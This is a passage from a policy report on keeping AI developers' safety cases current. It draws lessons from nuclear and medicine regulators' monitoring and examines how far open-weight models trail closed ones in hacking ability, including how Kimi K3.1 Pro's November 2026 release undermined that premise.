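After Fukushima, a task force at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended periodic re-evaluations of natural hazards. The agency chose instead to have its own staff monitor hazard information continuously. *Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazard Information (POANHI)* describes how the staff collect new data, models and methods from other agencies, industry, universities and foreign regulators.

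The staff combine each finding with earlier ones before judging whether it could affect safety, to avoid missing a large change that builds up in small steps. If the combined change looks significant, they refer it to a programme that can start research, question plant operators or take regulatory action. Otherwise, they record the assessment and share what they can with the public.

*Process for the Ongoing Assessment of Natural Hazards Information Periodic Report* (Martinez Navedo, 2025) covers the period from February 2024. The staff examined extreme rain at a plant in Ohio, a storm surge near a closed plant in Florida, and a small earthquake in Texas. They added the earthquake to a safety review already under way for a proposed research reactor, but found no need for regulatory action on any new information. That may mean the plants were well protected, or that the screening was too lenient.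 The report partly supports the first explanation, because the two plants either had defences designed for the hazard or stood above the water.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, was more critical. In April 2024 it concluded that the NRC had not fully developed the programme and did not use climate projections to assess risks when licensing plants. The NRC disagreed, arguing that its safety margins already covered plausible future hazards, but promised to address the GAO's recommendations. The GAO acknowledged that its analysis had not considered the height of individual sites or their protective measures. Whoever is right, monitoring still needs to be checked when a regulator does it instead of companies, because a regulator can also be satisfied too easily.

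The programme is slow by AI standards. The NRC approved it in 2017 and wrote internal procedures for it in 2019, eight years after the accident. Researchers published a better model of ground shaking in the central and eastern United States in December 2018. The NRC's staff evaluated it by September 2020 and sent the first plant a report on its site in May 2023. By June 2025 they had covered eight sites and expected to finish five more that year. A delay this long is more tolerable for earthquakes than for AI, because the ground barely changes while scientists improve their estimates of it.

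### One search for thousands of drug companies

Drug companies in the EU normally have to search medical journals for suspected side effects of their products and report them to EudraVigilance, a shared European database. This was wasteful for common medicines, because every company that sold ibuprofen, for example, had to look for the same articles, and several might report the same patient.

A European law therefore requires the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to search selected journals for certain substances. The professional society RAPS reported that the service began in July 2015 with 50 substances and that the agency estimated 4,000 companies would benefit. The service now covers 309 groups of substances and 100 groups of herbal substances, according to EMA's *Medical literature monitoring*. The agency gives priority to substances that many companies sell, because one search for these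 replaces the most duplicate work.

Under EMA's *Detailed guide regarding the monitoring of medical literature* (2015), a contractor searches a large database every weekday and two smaller ones every month, and must review each result within a day. The agency publishes the results, including the reason for keeping or rejecting each article, so companies and researchers can check whether the contractor missed something.

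The service identified over 58,000 cases in its first ten years and sent more than 101,000 reports to EudraVigilance, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). That averages about 10,000 reports a year, which is under 1 per cent of the almost 1.8 million the database received in 2025. Most of the rest come through companies and national authorities.

Companies pay for the service through an annual fee. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/568* (2024) set the fee at €230 for each "chargeable unit", which is roughly one product in one form in one country. A company that sells one brand of tablet in ten countries would pay €2,300 a year before any discount. The fee also supports databases and health data analysis, so we can't tell from it what the searches alone cost.

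The European Medicines Agency (EMA) charges companies an annual fee for medicines that national authorities have approved. Its *Annual fees payable to the European Medicines Agency* lists discounts of 25 per cent for generic medicines and 40 per cent for small and medium-sized companies, and the smallest companies pay nothing. Because the fee is compulsory, companies can't free-ride on one another, but the budget still limits how many substances the agency can cover.

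Companies must still search all relevant literature for substances that aren't on the agency's list. For substances that are, they must search any relevant journals the agency doesn't cover. They can download the cases the agency finds and use them to meet their obligations outside Europe. According to EMA's *Monitoring of medical literature and the entry of relevant information*, a company's reporting period starts when the agency makes the relevant information available, so a delay the company couldn't control doesn't make it late. The Code has no equivalent starting point for a developer that relies on someone else's test.

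Sharing the work also created problems for some companies. Citeline's *EMA's Medical Literature Monitoring Service Creates New Complexities For Pharma* reported in the service's first year that several companies were struggling to fit their own procedures to it. A company with one product on the list and another off it has to run two systems.

One patient's illness doesn't prove that a medicine caused it, so the agency and national authorities look for patterns across reports and pass the serious possibilities to a committee of regulators. In 2025 the committee assessed 60 of these and recommended changes to product information in response to 26. Companies must then update the information for their own products.

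From 2018, the EU also tried having companies search EudraVigilance for such patterns in selected substances. In almost eight years they sent 61 separate notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one, and the trial ended in 2025. This is some evidence that companies add little when public bodies already study the same data. It is weaker evidence of what companies would find in data that only they hold, which is the more important question for AI.

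### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is speed. AI models beat the UK institute's small test network and then its hardest one within about eight months. A government that reviewed its assumptions every 12 to 18 months could have missed both. Medicines regulators search for side effects daily, which is fast enough, but they take longer to judge the results. Of the 60 possible problems that the medicines committee assessed in 2025, 21 were still open at the end of the year.

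Outside assumptions also change differently in AI than in nuclear power. The NRC leaves man-made hazards out of its programme because they come from distinct local events, such as a new pipeline near a plant, which its ordinary rules can handle. Knowledge of natural hazards usually changes gradually and can affect many plants. A new AI model arrives suddenly, like a new pipeline, but can affect every developer's safety case at once.

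Measurement is also less mature in AI. TEPCO could compare its tsunami estimate with the plant's design height in metres, yet people still argued for years about whether the earthquake behind the estimate was realistic. AI has no similar unit for how well a model guides a novice through breaking into a company network. The medicines contractor works from published criteria for which articles count. Without comparable criteria, two AI testers could watch the same model and disagree about whether the premise had failed.

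Secrecy between competitors is a further problem. Anyone who pays for medical journals can read them, so the agency doesn't need the drug companies' permission. A similar service for AI could study research papers and downloadable models but would miss what developers had discovered with unreleased ones. The incentives also differ. A newly discovered side effect of ibuprofen hurts everyone who sells it, while a more capable AI model benefits its developer and may undermine only its rivals' safety cases. Still, competition doesn't make sharing impossible. Because the law requires it, 1,174 drug companies sent reports to EudraVigilance in 2025, many of them about products they sell in competition with one another.

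A shared search also saves less work in AI than in medicines. The medicines service spared thousands of companies from reading the same journals, whereas the Code's safety rules probably cover only a handful of developers. In AI, the case for having a public body do the monitoring therefore depends less on efficiency and more on avoiding a conflict of interest like TEPCO's.

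## How could the work be divided for one premise?

The developer of a closed model, which people can use only through a company's own service, may build its safety case on the premise that a would-be attacker cannot get comparable help from a model anyone can download. This premise is useful for comparing ways to divide the work because any institute can download such models and test them without a company's permission, and several already do.

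### How far do open models trail closed ones?

In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from China. CAISI's method assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>δ−θ</sup>), so a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. CAISI estimated these abilities and difficulties from thousands of answers, then looked for a closed American model of the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

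DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed to a list of tests beforehand, including some that weren't public.

Two government reports from July cover GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. They are CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Outside government, the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. One of them, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability. The newest result, from 8 December, is in UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos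 5* (2026).

| Who measured, and when | Open model | What they compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking ability | About 4 months |
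| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking ability | About 5 months |

The figures for general ability vary a lot, partly because the tests differ and partly because people count the lag differently. Raschka's figure rose from 64 days to 93 between 4 November and 3 December only because no better open model appeared in that time, and a developer could honestly quote either number.

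The figures for the lag in hacking ability are closer together, at four to seven months. CAISI and the UK institute used different tests, and both found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, however, the UK institute found it comparable to an older model. Through most of 2025, the UK institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. According to UK AISI, the gap has broadly held since July, but open models have become more capable because the closed models they trail made some very large jumps in the spring.

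### How the premise failed in November 2026

In July the premise looked safe for the leading American developers. UK AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, before its weights (the files needed to run it) were due to become public. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gave Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 for the top American models.

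Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut hacking data before releasing the weights on 4 November. The UK institute nevertheless found that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new simulated networks. The weights came out only 104 days after the reassuring assessment of Kimi K3, so a developer that had read that assessment in July and planned to look again in six months would not yet have done so.

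For a developer whose closed model is about as capable as Mythos 5, the premise is now false, at least for hacking. It probably still holds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which has completed the UK institute's hardest network, because neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 has done so. The same release can therefore undermine one company's safety case but not another's.

Comparisons of ability may also make the premise look safer than it is. In its July tests, CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. Attackers have to get past those safeguards but can remove an open model's, so an open model may help them more than a stronger closed model that refuses. Price matters too. The UK institute estimated that a long test run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

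But the simulated networks in the July tests had no active defenders, so the results may overstate what attackers could do in practice.

### Why total risk can rise while marginal risk falls

In the earlier invented example with a threshold of 10, a rival's unguarded model made a failing safety case pass. To see why, let *a* be the share of would-be attackers who can get dangerous help from the closed model despite its safeguards, and *b* the share who can get it from an open model. If the two are independent, the share who can get help from at least one is *a* + *b* − *ab*. Without the closed model it would be *b*, so the closed model adds *a*(1 − *b*), which falls as *b* rises.

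Before the open model's release, *b* is zero. If *a* is 10 per cent, then 10 per cent of attackers can get help, all because of the closed model. If 60 per cent of attackers can use the open model once it is released, the total rises to 64 per cent, while the closed model's contribution falls from 10 points to 4. If the developer's limit for marginal risk were 5 points, its safety case would fail before the release and pass afterwards, even though more than six times as many attackers could then get help.

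The closed model's safeguards still matter in this example. If the developer removed them, everybody could get help and the model's contribution would rise from 4 points to 40. But if 95 per cent of attackers could use the open model, the closed model would contribute only 5 points even without safeguards. In reality, people who can get round safeguards are probably also better than average at running an open model, which would make the closed model's contribution smaller. It would be larger if attackers could do more with both models than with either alone.

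A developer should therefore report both numbers when the premise fails, whoever does the monitoring.

### Three ways to assign the six tasks

The three arrangements below are illustrations, although institutes already do some of the work in the third. Each shows who would have been responsible for the six tasks when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

| Task | The developer does everything | A regulator sets the premise for all | An institute publishes and developers reply |
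|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the premise | Developer | Regulator | Developer, which registers it with the institute |
| Watching it | Developer | Regulator, with hired testers | Institute |
| Judging whether it still holds | Developer | Regulator | Institute for the open model's abilities; developer for what they mean for its own case |
| Telling those who rely on it | Developer | Regulator, by public notice | Institute, by public notice and a message to each registered developer |
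| Revising the case and acting | Developer | Developer, under orders if necessary | Developer, by a deadline |
| Checking that all this was done | Developer's internal auditors | An outside auditor | Regulator |

If the developer does everything, the arrangement is most likely to fail when the developer judges whether the premise still holds. It can choose among tests that put open models anywhere from two to eight months behind. It would prefer the longer lag when arguing that attackers have little help available and the shorter one when arguing that its own model adds little, and nothing prevents it from using both. It could reduce this problem by writing a test and a pass mark into the safety case before the next open model appears, much as CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance. For example, it could agree that the premise fails once an open model completes the same simulated network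 as its own model. An outside reviewer could then check the result without reopening the argument about which test to use.

A regulator could end such arguments by telling every developer what to assume about open models, as nuclear regulators do with attackers. The most likely failure is a late decision. One ruling would change many safety cases, so companies would have good reason to contest it and officials would want to be sure before issuing it. The regulator could reduce the delay by issuing a provisional notice that binds developers until it finishes the full assessment.

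A single official estimate would also be a problem, because the cautious assumption differs between total and marginal risk. A developer estimating total risk is being cautious if it assumes that open models are strong, since attackers can then get more help, but for marginal risk the cautious assumption is that they are weak, since more of the danger then comes from the developer's own model. The regulator could set a range instead. If it adopted the UK institute's July range of four to seven months, developers would assume a four-month lag for total risk and a seven-month lag for marginal risk. The regulator could also let developers make more cautious assumptions without permission, which would limit the damage if the official range were wrong.

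Institutes already do the first part of the third arrangement. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, and the UK institute published its result for Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 days after the weights came out. But they don't keep a register of which safety cases depend on the premise, and developers have no deadline for replying. The UK institute presents the lag mainly as time for network defenders to prepare.

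If developers had to reply, many would probably write that they had considered the finding and that their safety case remained valid. A short list of compulsory questions would make that harder. The developer would have to name the claims that depend on the premise, decide whether each still holds, give its total and marginal risk before and after the finding, and explain what it will change. It would also help if the regulator treated the affected claims as unsupported when no adequate answer arrived in time, though an institute can't impose that default by itself.

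The third arrangement also depends on the institute testing the right model soon enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may publish measurements some time after a release, or skip a release, because its capacity is limited. A government could reduce this risk by funding two institutes and requiring at least one to test any new leading open model within a month. It could also let developers submit their own test results when neither institute has published any.

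None of the three arrangements can make the premise true again, because people will already have copied the open model and its developer can't recall it. A closed developer can drop the argument, keep or strengthen its own safeguards, and give defenders early access to its best models. Whoever is responsible for monitoring can then start watching for open models to reach the next level of ability.

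### How long would it take to respond?

If a developer reviews a premise every *T* months and the premise fails at a random moment, the wait until the next review is equally likely to be any length from zero to *T* months. The average wait is *T*/2 months and the longest is *T*.

How much that matters depends on how quickly AI improves. One guide is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup> in *t* months.

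| Time between reviews | Average wait | Longest wait | Growth during the average wait | Growth during the longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |

Somebody still has to test the new model after noticing it, and the developer has to respond. A developer that worked alone and reviewed the premise every six months would take 91 days on average to notice the model. If it then tested the model for 20 business days, the period the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, it would have results after about 119 days, and time horizons would have roughly doubled by then.

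The wait for an institute's finding on Kimi K3.1 Pro was 34 days. A hypothetical two-week deadline for replies would bring the total to 48 days, enough time for time horizons to grow by a factor of about 1.4. A regulator that started from the same finding, consulted companies for 60 days and then gave them two weeks to respond would take 108 days, hardly faster than the developer working alone. If it replaced the consultation with a provisional notice issued within ten days, the total would fall to 58 days.

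A developer can also use the lag to decide when to check for open models that match closed ones. Closed models reached the level of Mythos 5 in June, so a lag of four to seven months meant an open model would be expected to match it between October and January. A developer that checked every month from October would have noticed Kimi K3.1 Pro within a month of its weights being released. With the same lag, an open model may beat the UK institute's hardest network between April and July 2027, or somewhat earlier if the lag is counted from the release of OpenAI's models instead of the institute's report of 1 December.

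### What METR's measure says about the premise

METR's measure can help in deciding how often to check the premise, but it can't show whether the premise is true. METR mostly uses software tasks with answers it can check, whereas the premise is about the help a particular kind of attacker can get. A model could still be unable to guide a novice after its time horizon doubled, or it could become much better at guiding one with little change in its time horizon. The figures are also for the best public models, most of which can't be downloaded.

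The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If the doubling time were 10 per cent longer or shorter than 3.6 months, time horizons would grow 2.9 or 3.6 times in six months instead of 3.2, which would hardly change a review schedule. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It would therefore be unwise to write a safety case in which the premise fails when an open model's time horizon reaches a set length, such as 20 hours.

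The trend may not carry over to messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an account of the November update in which METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures. That comparison covers research inside AI companies rather than attackers' work, but it is a good reason to test the premise directly.

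The measure does show that an old review schedule can become too slow. In METR's original data from 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, so they grew 1.8 times in six months. At the current pace, the same growth takes about three months. By the same standard, a developer that thought a review every six months was enough in early 2025 should now review this premise every three months.

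### What others have proposed

No published proposal appears to assign all six tasks for a premise like this one, but several cover part of the work. Lee and colleagues' scheme includes a registry of safety cases, but they don't say who should watch rival models. Ziosi and colleagues don't name a lead for choosing the baseline.

METR has proposed to do more of the watching and judging itself. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry. This resembles the third arrangement because one outside body would assess many developers and publish its findings. But the plan covers loss of control rather than attackers, and developers would have no duty to answer.

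In November, the chairmen of two US House committees made a different kind of proposal in a joint report on Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that American businesses already use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track. They recommend, among other things, finding out which models are running and sharing information about threats. The results could show how people misuse open models in practice, which tests can't. However, the proposal is meant to secure American networks and reduce dependence on China, not to keep developers' safety cases up to date.

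These proposals would work better together. A registry like the one Lee and colleagues suggest could record which safety cases assume that open models offer no comparable help, and an institute could use it to send each finding to the right developers. Companies might object that it would show attackers where safety cases are weakest, so the institute would have to keep the entries confidential and publish only the findings. A regulator would still have to set the deadline for developers to reply.
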